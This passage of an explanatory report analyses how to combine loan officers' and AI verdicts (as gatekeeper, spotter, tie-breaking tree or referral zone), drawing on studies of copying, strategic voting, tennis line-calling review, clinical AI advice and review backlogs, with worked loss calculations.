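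### Model updates and re-testing

An organisation's risk profile can change when a supplier updates the model, even if no rule changes. In the 20-token bet, Mikaelson and colleagues measured a certainty equivalent of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Given a choice between the bet and a sure 8 tokens, GPT-4.1 would usually take the sure tokens and the other two would usually take the bet. The smaller versions showed no steady trend. The "mini" model rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while the "nano" model had fallen from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4.

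Approval rates can shift just as much. Suppose the lender's gatekeeper has GPT-4.1-mini's rates from the table, and an update gives it GPT-5.6 Sol's. Out of 1,000 applications, of which 200 are bad, the number of loans falls from about 657 to 503. Bad loans drop from 37 to 12, but the lender also turns away about 130 more good borrowers. This is an improvement at K = 4 but a loss at K = 0.25, where the lender might blame the economy rather than the update for the fall in business.

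The lender should therefore use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and re-test before it changes the version, the prompt or the cut-off. It can run the old and new set-ups on the same labelled applications and have people review any that get different verdicts. Im recommends a similar routine for each new build of an AI agent. The lender should then recalculate the pair's errors and its loss, and reconsider the cut-off and the role. It should also repeat the gamble test with the real prompt and realistic loan sizes, because the AI's tendency to approve volatile loans can change even if a_G and a_B stay the same.

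The labelled set has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. If the true a_B is 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for a test on 100 bad applications and about 2 points for a test on 1,000. For a gatekeeper at K = 4, an error of 6 points in a_B changes the estimated loss by about 0.05, or $19,000.

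## How people change their decisions when an AI shares them

Tests on past applications can show how the AI will vote. The officer's past record is a weaker guide, because people may judge differently when they share a decision. The calculations so far use the same approval rates for the officer in every arrangement. But an officer might copy the AI's verdict, deliberately change their standard, or read less carefully if a gatekeeper will also check the application.

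In the extreme case, the officer approves every application and leaves the checking to the gatekeeper. The pair then makes exactly the AI's decisions, and its loss at K = 4 rises from 0.36 to 0.50. The same thing happens with a spotter if the officer rejects everything it hasn't approved, and the loss at K = 0.25 rises from 0.09 to 0.125. In both cases, the lender still pays for the officer's time but gets only the AI's judgement.

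Smaller changes can help or hurt. The next table shows an officer working beside a gatekeeper at K = 4. The lenient and strict rows assume the officer's impressions of good and bad applicants follow two bell curves of equal width, as the AI's scores did earlier.

| The officer's behaviour | Good applications approved by officer | Bad applications approved by officer | Pair's loss at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
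| As before | 80% | 20% | 0.36 |
| More lenient on borderline cases | 91% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Approves half of all applications unread | 90% | 60% | 0.43 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Much stricter | 51% | 5% | 0.56 |

The lenient officer has the best standard for this arrangement. When the AI must also approve, the likelihood ratio the officer should require falls from 4 to 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, as the AI's cut-off did earlier. The officer who skips half the reading approves almost the same share of good applications as the lenient officer, but far more of the bad ones. The strict officer uses the standard that would be right for deciding alone at K = 4. Combined with a gatekeeper, this standard makes the pair do worse than the AI would alone.

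### Copying and blind voting

An officer who sees the AI's verdict first may repeat it. Repeating a gatekeeper AI's verdict has the same effect as approving applications unread, because the officer's vote counts only when the AI has approved. If the officer copies the AI 80% of the time, the pair's loss rises to 0.47. Yet the officer's verdicts would be right 88% of the time instead of 80%, so a manager who looked only at the officer's accuracy would see an improvement.

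Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated copying in a committee of four AI agents, where one proposes and three review the proposal. Each agent is right 90% of the time on its own. On one task in ten, a common cause makes all four right or all four wrong. On the other tasks, their errors are independent. The majority decides, and ties are broken at random.

| | Reviewers never copy | Reviewers copy the proposer 80% of the time |
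|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Majority is wrong | 3.52% | 9.64% |
| All reviewers approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |

With copying, the committee looks more certain but makes nearly three times as many mistakes, which brings its error rate close to a single agent's. If the reviewers vote blind, committing to a verdict before seeing anyone else's, the error rate stays at 3.52%. The 80% copying rate is an assumption, so these figures show how much damage copying could do but aren't evidence of how often people copy an AI.

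Copying is hard to detect because it can leave the same records as shared errors. Suppose two equally accurate judges vote in turn, each with a private error rate of e. A common cause decides both judgements in a share m of cases, and the second judge copies the first in a share c. They can disagree only if their private judgements differ and the second judge doesn't copy, so

chance of disagreement = 2e(1 − e) × (1 − m) × (1 − c)

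Let e be 10%. If m is 80% and nobody copies, the judges disagree in 3.6% of cases and are both wrong in 8.2%. Both figures are the same if their private judgements are independent but the second judge copies the first 80% of the time, so you couldn't tell the two explanations apart even with a complete list of votes and correct answers.

Blind voting can show whether shared errors come from a common cause or from copying. Hiding the first vote changes nothing if the cause is common, but if the second judge was copying, disagreement rises to 18% and the judges are wrong together in only 1% of cases. The lender needs to know which problem it has, because hiding the AI's verdict stops copying, while errors with a common cause call for a different AI or different evidence. Preventing copying is especially important for an organisation that re-examines only the cases on which its judges disagree,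 because copying removes many of the disagreements that would have prompted a second look.

### Voting as if everyone else had agreed

An officer can also respond to an AI without seeing its verdict, by reasoning about when their own vote matters. Political scientists call this strategic voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied it in 1998 to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the others vote to convict, so a strategic juror votes as if the others have done so. Those eleven votes for guilt may outweigh the juror's own doubts.

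Suppose twelve jurors are each as accurate as the officer, and K for the proposal "convict" is 1, so all twelve must vote to convict. If they all vote according to their own impressions, they convict only 7% of guilty defendants. But if the jurors are strategic, each would do better to vote for conviction whatever their own impression. As more jurors do so, a vote to convict becomes weaker evidence. They reach a balance when a juror who believes the defendant is innocent still votes to convict 81% of the time. The jury then convicts 63% of the guilty and 14% of the innocent. If seven votes were enough and jurors followed their own impressions, it would convict 98% of the guilty and 0.4% of the innocent.

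Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that a unanimity rule can lead juries to convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than other rules. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, answered that the case for unanimity is stronger once a model includes mistrials and discussion between jurors. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested laboratory groups of three and six. It found that, as the theory predicts, many people voted to convict under unanimity when their own information pointed to innocence, but the groups' final decisions fitted the theory less well.

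Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, tested the same reasoning in business decisions. They describe a venture capital firm that wanted to invest more, so it began accepting any start-up that received at least one vote in favour. The partners then became much less willing to vote yes. In ten experiments, MBA students, executives and other working adults played members of an investment committee and voted on nine real start-ups whose names had been disguised.

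| Rule | Average number of yes votes out of nine |
|---|---|
| One yes is enough to invest | 2.86 |
| Two yes votes are needed | 3.89 |
| One no is enough to block | 5.26 |
| Three no votes are needed to block | 4.66 |

The top two rows come from one experiment and the bottom two from another, so only rows within each pair are comparable. People were stricter when their approval alone could commit the firm and more lenient when any colleague could stop the investment. In a separate experiment where one yes was enough to invest, some participants first imagined that the team had invested only because of their vote. They approved 3.45 start-ups on average, compared with 3.84 for those who wrote about something else. This difference supports the strategic explanation.

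Changes in voting can therefore cancel part of the effect of a new rule. The number of investments did not differ significantly between the one-vote and two-vote rules across the 50 teams in two of the experiments, but this sample is small, so the rule may still have had some effect. The rule did not detectably change participants' choices between lotteries, which fits the earlier distinction between a strict standard and an aversion to risk.

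### Strategic voting with an AI

All the voters in those experiments had human partners, but the same logic can apply when the partner is an AI. Each vote becomes weaker evidence when every juror adjusts, whereas an AI with a fixed cut-off doesn't adjust, so its approval is equally strong evidence however the officer votes. If the officer shares the lender's aims and knows the AI's approval rates, voting strategically can therefore reduce the pair's loss but not increase it.

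At K = 1, for example, it is best to let the AI decide alone, and a strategic officer working with a gatekeeper would do so by approving everything. At K = 4, an officer with only a yes-or-no impression should keep voting by it, and one who can tell borderline cases from clear ones should be somewhat more lenient.

A weak gatekeeper can be worse than none if the officer trusts it too much. Suppose it has the approval rates measured for GPT-4.1-mini in the previous section, 97% for good cases and 92% for bad ones, so its approval is almost worthless as evidence. If the officer relaxes as in the lenient row of the table, the pair's loss rises from 0.96 to 1.44, compared with 1.00 for the officer alone before the AI was introduced.

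Experienced officers may not adjust at all. In one of Piezunka and Schilke's experiments, each participant was told that they knew more than their teammates about five of the start-ups and less about the other four. The voting rule clearly affected votes on the four they were told they knew less about, but had no detectable effect on votes on the other five. An officer who has interviewed the applicant may feel they have better information than any credit model uses, and so ignore the AI's role even where a different standard would help.

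### Care and the fear of being overruled

A common worry about automatic checks is that people will stop taking care. Professional tennis is a good test of this because it introduced electronic review in 2006. Umpires still called each ball in or out, but players could challenge a call. The Hawk-Eye camera system then showed where the ball had landed, and the umpires had to reverse any wrong call in front of the crowd.

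*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's singles matches played without Hawk-Eye review to 589 played with it. Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye to record ball positions before players could use it to challenge calls, so the researchers could identify umpires' mistakes both with and without review. They also reconstructed the umpires' original calls, including those that nobody challenged.

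The study found no evidence that umpires took less care. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the share of wrong calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be chance. But the kind of mistake changed. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that umpires wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

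The likely reason is that reversing a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than reversing a wrong "in" call. If the umpires call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is usually settled. If they wrongly call it out, they have already stopped the rally, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Players' challenges corrected 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls. Umpires therefore seem to have avoided the more awkward reversal, even though it was less likely.

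Calls within the same match fit this explanation, because umpires called more close balls "in" after a successful challenge to an "out" call. The comparison between tournaments is weaker evidence because organisers did not introduce review at random. When Almog and colleagues used only events they observed under both systems, the overall shift towards "in" fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

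The change in errors also affects what review is worth. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, Almog and colleagues calculate that the umpires' response justifies spending about 32% more on review. But if an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the response makes review less valuable. An organisation would miss this effect if it tested an AI on decisions made before the review began.

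The tennis example suggests that the lender's officers could become too strict, rather than careless. A gatekeeper overrules only approvals, so an officer who dislikes being overruled can avoid it by rejecting more applications. A lender that counts vetoes against its officers would encourage this, and might end up with an officer like the strict one in the table and a loss of 0.56. The comparison has limits, since a veto on a loan is less public than a reversed call in tennis, and the lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

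### Too many warnings

Where the AI only advises, officers can respond to its mistakes by ignoring it. One form of this is alarm fatigue, the tendency to disregard warnings after too many false ones. It is most likely where bad cases are rare, because even an accurate AI then produces mostly false alarms. If one applicant in five is bad, the AI in the running example flags 260 of 1,000 applications, and 69% of those flags are correct. If one in 65 is bad, it flags about 112, and only 12% are correct.

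A stricter standard for flags makes each one more believable. With the bell curves used earlier, if the lender set the AI to flag only 1% of good applications, it would flag about 19 in every 1,000 applications, nearly half of them correctly. The AI would catch 59% of bad applications instead of 90%, but that is no loss if the officer would have ignored a third of the more frequent flags. The best setting for an adviser therefore depends on how officers react to its flags. Officers can't ignore a gatekeeper whose veto is final, but if they can override it, they may get into the habit of doing so.

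### When an extra safeguard reduces safety

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that this can backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants, and Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security. The safeguards may fail together, as a person and an AI do when they make the same errors. Each guard may try less hard because others are present. And managers may take more risks because they feel better protected.

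The loan example shows how the last two reasons can combine. A gatekeeper reduces the officer's wrong-approval rate from 20% to 2%, so the lender's losses on bad loans would return to their old level only if it attracted ten times as many bad applicants or made each loan ten times as large. If the officer relies on the gatekeeper and approves everything, the rate falls only to 10%. Doubling the size of each loan then cancels the benefit, and any larger increase leaves the lender losing more on bad loans than before it bought the AI.

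Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why extra safeguards can reduce safety. The simulation shows that this can happen under plausible assumptions, but not that it usually does. Tennis umpires, for example, showed no sign of reduced effort.

### The dominance trap

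When people see an AI's advice and then make the final decision, their decisions can be less accurate than the AI's alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In three of the studies, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians' first diagnoses, and the accuracy of the final answers fell between the two.

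| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final answer | Clinician rightly overrode AI | Clinician wrongly overrode AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
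| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The last two columns explain most of the pattern. If clinicians never abandon a diagnosis on which they and the AI agree, they can beat the AI only by overriding it rightly more often than wrongly. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, this condition is also enough to make the final answers better than either would give alone. In all four studies where the AI was clearly better, the clinicians overrode it wrongly at least as often as rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

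In the four unsuccessful studies, too little trust in the AI did more damage than too much. When clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 1,019 times and gave way 169 times. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction 677 times but kept their wrong answer 1,339 times, or in two-thirds of cases.

As AI improves, it also becomes harder for a person with the final say to avoid making its results worse, even if people behave exactly as before. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 18% of cases, and only the person is right in 8%. Even someone who never gives up a correct answer must accept at least 56% of the AI's corrections for the final decisions to be as accurate as the AI's alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, they must accept about 92%.

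These studies did not compare strong and weak AI under controlled conditions, and five of the seven used a simulated AI. They tested AI as an adviser, whereas a gatekeeper or spotter overrules the officer in one of the two possible disagreements, which limits the harm a stubborn officer can do. The officer can still wrongly reject an application that a gatekeeper has approved, or wrongly approve one that a spotter has rejected.

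### Remedies

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's verdict preserves their independent judgement, but it doesn't help them decide when to defer to the AI. All seven medical studies did this, and four still ended with worse results than the AI alone. If the lender instead combines the officer's first verdict with the AI's by a fixed rule, the officer can't copy the AI or override it. The officer therefore can't correct an AI mistake that becomes obvious only when the two verdicts are compared.

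Discussion before a vote may also help. In one of Piezunka and Schilke's experiments, the voting rule affected votes less when groups talked first. They did not test whether discussion improved the decisions, and it could also spread the first speaker's mistake.

Wang tested whether it is worth measuring how much reviewers copy and choosing the committee's arrangement based on the result. In a simulation with frequent copying, a policy that compared reviewers' verdicts before and after they saw the proposal reduced the error rate to 1.77%, compared with 3.52% for a fixed committee that voted without seeing it. But after subtracting the cost of the measurements, the fixed committee gave better value in five of the six simulated settings. Hiding the AI's verdict may therefore be the better choice for a lender that can't afford continuous testing.

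Campagner and colleagues propose training people on examples of AI mistakes, showing them where the AI is uncertain, and having the AI withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. They did not test these ideas.

A lender could check its own officers by mixing past applications it knows to be bad into their normal work. With fifty such cases, it could estimate an officer's approval rate for bad applications to within about 13 percentage points. That should usually be enough to tell whether an officer is usefully lenient, approving 36% of bad applications as in the first table, or is approving half of all applications unread, which raises the figure to 60%.

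## Arrangements between veto and single approval

When an officer and the AI disagree about an application, the lender rejects it if the AI is a gatekeeper and approves it if the AI is a spotter. The lender can instead ask a second officer to settle each disagreement, or let the AI decide the clear applications alone and give officers only the doubtful ones. Either arrangement can lead to fewer costly mistakes than a simple gatekeeper or spotter, but using a second officer takes far more staff time.

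### A second person to break ties

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues propose a simple way to break ties between a person and an AI. The two judge a case independently, and if they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, much as a third reader does in some breast-screening programmes.

Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final decision can be right in three ways. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, their probabilities are:

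- the first person and the AI are both right: p × q = 0.72
- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: p × (1 − q) × p = 0.064
- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − p) × q × p = 0.144

This arrangement is right 92.8% of the time. The second person judges only the 26% of cases on which the first person and the AI disagree, so each case takes 1.26 people on average. A majority vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree, is right 89.6% of the time and takes 2.32 people on average.

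The tree always reaches the verdict that a majority of the two people and the AI would reach, so the order of voting affects only how many cases need a second person. If both people voted first and the AI broke ties, every case would need both. It also makes sense to save the best judge for the ties. If a senior officer who is right 90% of the time settles them, accuracy rises to 95.4%, provided the disputed cases are no harder than the rest.

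For the lender, the tree makes each kind of error 7.2% of the time, so its loss is 0.072 × (1 + K). This is lower than the gatekeeper's loss when K is below 4, and lower than the spotter's when K is above 0.25. Outside that range, the second officer does more harm than good. One officer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% ÷ 20%), so when K is above 4 it is too weak to justify approving a disputed application.

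### The tree on six datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases. They combined the AI's verdicts with those of every pair of people, and chose the AI cut-off that made the tree most accurate.

| Judgement | Cases | People | Tree's gain over a three-person majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
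| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Rearrest of a defendant within two years | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events (ForecastBench) | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it was more accurate than even a majority of 15 people in every dataset. The gains persisted when Berger and colleagues chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

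The tree and the AI alone reach different decisions only when both people disagree with the AI. In the example above, two people rightly overrule the AI in 6.4% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) and wrongly overrule it in 3.6% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9), so the tree is right 2.8 percentage points more often than the AI alone. This lead disappears if the AI is much better than the people. The AI does better alone once its accuracy exceeds 94% if people are right 80% of the time, or 69% if people are right 60% of the time.

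Shared errors reduce the lead further. Berger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In all six datasets, people agreed with the AI and with each other more than expected by chance, and in five they agreed more with each other than with the AI. People catch fewer of the AI's errors when they make the same ones, and they outvote a correct AI more often when their own errors coincide.

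Even a fairly low κ reverses the result. If κ is 0.2 both between people and between a person and the AI, the paper's formulas give 4.5% rightful overrulings and 5.5% wrongful ones. The tree is then right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the AI at 90%, while the three-person majority falls to 86.1%. Using the agreement measured in each dataset, the same model correctly predicted that the tree would beat the majority but not the AI.

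The tree would probably trail a current AI by even more, because the best forecaster in the ForecastBench data was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The study also reused old votes, so nobody in it knew they were settling a dispute. On this evidence, the main reason to choose the tree over the AI alone is that at least one person agrees with every decision.

### From unanimity to polyarchy

Changing the AI's cut-off moves the tree between single approval and unanimity. If the AI approves everything, an application passes if either of the two officers approves it, which is a polyarchy. If the AI rejects everything, both officers must approve, which is unanimity. Cut-offs in between give results that neither rule can. In each of the six datasets, at least one cut-off let the tree make fewer errors of both kinds than the three-person majority.

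The AI's vote matters only when the two officers disagree, which happens equally often on good and bad applications. Its best cut-off is therefore the same as if it were deciding alone. At K = 4, moving to that cut-off lowers the tree's loss from 0.36 to 0.32.

The lender can also use the second officer for only one kind of dispute. The rule found earlier to be best for this group at K = 4 does this by requiring approval from the AI and at least one officer. If the AI goes first, its rejections are final, and the second officer reads only applications that the AI approved and the first officer rejected. With the best cut-off, the loss is 0.27.

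### Two cut-offs and a zone for referral

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a design in which the AI has two cut-offs and people judge only the cases between them. The cut-offs create three zones, and the AI has a different role in each.

| AI's score | Outcome | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper cut-off | Approved with no human review | Spotter |
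| Between the cut-offs | A person decides | No vote, or adviser if the person sees the score |
| Below the lower cut-off | Rejected with no human review | Gatekeeper |

Muric and Minton assume that the AI's score is an accurate probability and that reviewers never make mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the AI is most likely to be wrong about a case when the score is 50%. An organisation that has time to review only some cases should therefore review those with scores closest to 50%.

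A bad loan costs the lender $8,000 and a lost customer only $500, so an AI deciding alone should approve an applicant only if the chance that they are good is above 94%. The most doubtful cases are around that point, and reviews are most useful there. If the officer approves 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones, as before, referring an application is better than rejecting it when the chance is above 80%, and better than approving it when the chance is below 98.5%. These limits match the best cut-offs found earlier for a gatekeeper and a spotter.

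With the bell curves used earlier, the AI would approve 465 of 1,000 applications, reject 260 and refer 275. The loss at K = 4 is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best gatekeeper and 0.91 for the best spotter. Much of the benefit comes from a few reviews. Referring only the 80 applications where review is most valuable lowers the loss to 0.32, from 0.37 for the AI alone.

This assumes that the officer is as accurate on doubtful applications as on the rest. If the AI's hard cases are also hard for people, and the officer judges only 65% of them correctly, the loss with 275 referrals rises to 0.38, slightly higher than with no referrals. A lender should therefore measure its officers' accuracy inside the referral zone, since their overall accuracy may be much higher.

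A narrow referral zone also can't remove many errors. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that checks legal clauses. One version decided 98.6% of test examples by itself and got 1.2% of those wrong. Overall errors hardly changed, because the model had been wrong only 1% to 3% of the time before it referred anything. The design had looked safer on the examples used to choose the cut-offs, where the automatic error rate was 0.17%.

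Some AI scores are too coarse for precise cut-offs. In a test of medical AI, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) found that the AI gave more than 60% of cases a probability of either 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted to accept the more certain half and review the rest would have had to split a large group of cases with identical scores.

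### When the AI is confidently wrong

Referral works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also estimated the overlap between human and AI errors, tested this on eight sets of questions related to AI safety. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers from committees of three people without AI help, from Sonnet, and from rules that chose between the two. One rule took the human answer whenever Sonnet's confidence fell below a cut-off.

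| Task | Test items | People | Sonnet | Best of three referral rules | Right source always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 412 | 46 | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40 | 49 | 47 | 61 |
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71 | 73 | 74 | 84 |
| Factual questions | 240 | 80 | 81 | 86 | 91 |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 371 | 47 | 47 | 48 | 61 |
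| Bias and fairness | 58 | 38 | 84 | 81 | 91 |
| Whether a household robot should do a task | 511 | 85 | 78 | 79 | 88 |
| Whether an AI agent is acting suspiciously | 106 | 60 | 69 | 70 | 85 |
| All | 3,163 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 79 |

Always choosing the right source would have added 12 points to Sonnet's accuracy, but the best rule added only one. The main success was a gain of five points on the factual questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

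The robot tasks show how referral can fail. Sonnet answered each question five times, and Shi and colleagues measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. Sonnet wrongly approved 39 unsafe tasks all five times, so the referral rule kept its answers even though the people were right.

A veto would have worked better there. People and Sonnet disagreed on 66 of the tasks that spelled out the objects and actions. People rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and wrongly refused 15 safe ones. Sonnet refused the other three, which people accepted, and two of those were unsafe. Refusing every disputed task would have been right 50 times out of 66. Confidence rules miss this pattern because they depend on how sure each side is, not on which side accepted the task.

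People who had Sonnet's help also did worse on the questions it got wrong. Unassisted people answered these questions correctly 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, so they may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result adds to the earlier case for hiding the AI's answer from reviewers.

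### Reading time and delay

The arrangements differ more in the work they create than in their losses. The next table assumes K = 4, independent errors and the best cut-off for each arrangement. "Decided at once" means the applicant doesn't have to wait for an officer.

| Arrangement | Loss | Officer readings per 1,000 applications | Decided at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.37 | 0 | 1,000 |
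| AI as gatekeeper, one officer | 0.36 | 740 | 260 |
| AI as gatekeeper, either of two officers can approve | 0.27 | 860 | 290 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 0.32 | 1,310 | 0 |
| Two cut-offs | 0.27 | 275 | 725 |
| Majority of three officers | 0.52 | 2,320 | 0 |

Compared with the AI alone, the two cut-offs save the lender about $37,000 per 1,000 applications, or $135 per reading. The tree saves about $20,000, or $15 per reading, so it is worthwhile only if an officer's reading costs less than $15 or the lender wants a person involved in every decision. But the two cut-offs reject 80 good applicants per 1,000 without a person reviewing the decision.

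These savings depend on officers being able to read applications as fast as the arrangement requires. Suppose 100 applications arrive each day and the officers can read 80. The two cut-offs require about 27 readings a day and the single-officer gatekeeper 74, but the tree requires 131. After 20 working days, the tree's backlog would be about 13 days of reading. If the number of applications tripled, even the two cut-offs would require slightly more readings than the officers could do.

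*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI came to write most of their code. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company coped mainly by reducing human review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, which made the AI a spotter. Changes written by AI still took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

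The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, including code that becomes harder to maintain.

An organisation can plan for a backlog by referring fewer cases as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule when experts never make mistakes but have limited time. In their main experiment, a wrong AI answer costs 1, an expert review costs 0.25, and each case in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds, so each case already waiting delays a new one by about 2.9 rounds, at a cost of 0.086. Ignoring cases that have yet to arrive, their formula says to refer a case if

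AI's chance of being right < 0.69 − 0.086 × number of cases waiting

When the queue is empty, the system should refer a case to a person if the AI is less than 69% likely to be right. This threshold falls to 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. Allowing for future arrivals lowers these thresholds further. The queue in the experiment holds up to eight cases, and when it is full, the AI's answer stands even if it is likely to be wrong.

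Reviewers' accuracy may also change with their workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this in its referral model and sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of cases people receive.

Referring fewer cases to people also makes it harder to notice that the AI is wrong, because the organisation learns the right answer only for the cases they review. Saketos and colleagues therefore assume that the AI is unreliable on each type of case until enough reviews show otherwise. Trusting the AI's confidence instead can lead to large losses. On a set of medical exam questions, a small language model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. In tests on those questions, a system that treated agreement as the probability of being right had at least 20 times the avoidable losses of the best method.

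Another safeguard is to check some of the cases the AI decides alone. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-checking system in which the AI passes items it scores as unlikely to be low-quality and sends the rest to people. People also audit a sample of the items it passed. A lender could likewise have officers re-read some automatic approvals. Automatic rejections are harder to check unless the lender makes some of those loans.

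## Evidence from medical screening and diagnosis

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of these arrangements. Researchers have replaced a human reader with AI, used AI to decide how many people read a scan, and had it check scans that people had already cleared. In each case the proposal is to recall a woman for more tests, which is the right decision if she has cancer. A wrong approval is a false alarm, and a wrong rejection is a missed cancer. An AI gatekeeper can stop a recall that radiologists would have made, and a spotter can cause one that they would not have made.

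Cancer is rare among the women who attend screening, which raises K, as in the earlier screening example. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, K is 199 times the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed cancer. This favours a gatekeeper if a missed cancer is less than 199 times as bad as a false alarm, and a spotter if it is more.

### Gatekeeper or second opinion

Some clinics already use an AI as a binding gatekeeper. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and patients with a negative result get no referral to a specialist. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, note that fewer than 15% of diabetic patients have the recommended yearly examination. Without the AI, many of these patients would not be examined at all, so even a gatekeeper that misses some cases can reduce the number missed overall.

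Dai and Singh modelled when an AI should assess a patient before the specialist and when it should do so afterwards. If the AI goes first, it is a gatekeeper, because only patients with a positive result see the specialist. If the specialist goes first, the AI gives a second opinion on every patient, and the specialist makes the final decision. This second opinion is close to a spotter's vote, but the specialist may reject it, and it can also lead the specialist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

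The model assumes that the two judge independently but that the first verdict acts as an anchor, meaning that it has an undue influence on the final decision. Suppose the AI goes first and finds disease, and the specialist then finds none. Let p be the chance of disease before any test. Using the earlier symbols for approval rates, the chance that the specialist's "no" prevails is

(1 − p) × a_B ÷ (p × (1 − h_G))

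or 1 if the result is above 1. The top line is the chance that the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm. The bottom line is the chance that the patient is ill and the specialist missed it. If the specialist goes first, the fraction turns upside down and gives the chance that the AI's "yes" prevails.

In one of Dai and Singh's examples, the AI detects 97% of disease and correctly clears 62% of healthy patients, while the specialist detects 77% and clears 95%. If a patient has a 20% chance of having the disease, a false alarm by the AI is 6.6 times as likely as a miss by the specialist. The specialist's "no" therefore always prevails over the AI's "yes" when the AI goes first. When the specialist goes first, the AI's "yes" prevails 15% of the time, so whether a patient gets treatment can depend on the order alone.

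A missed diagnosis costs 150 in this example and an unnecessary treatment costs 50. The model's formulas then give these average costs per patient:

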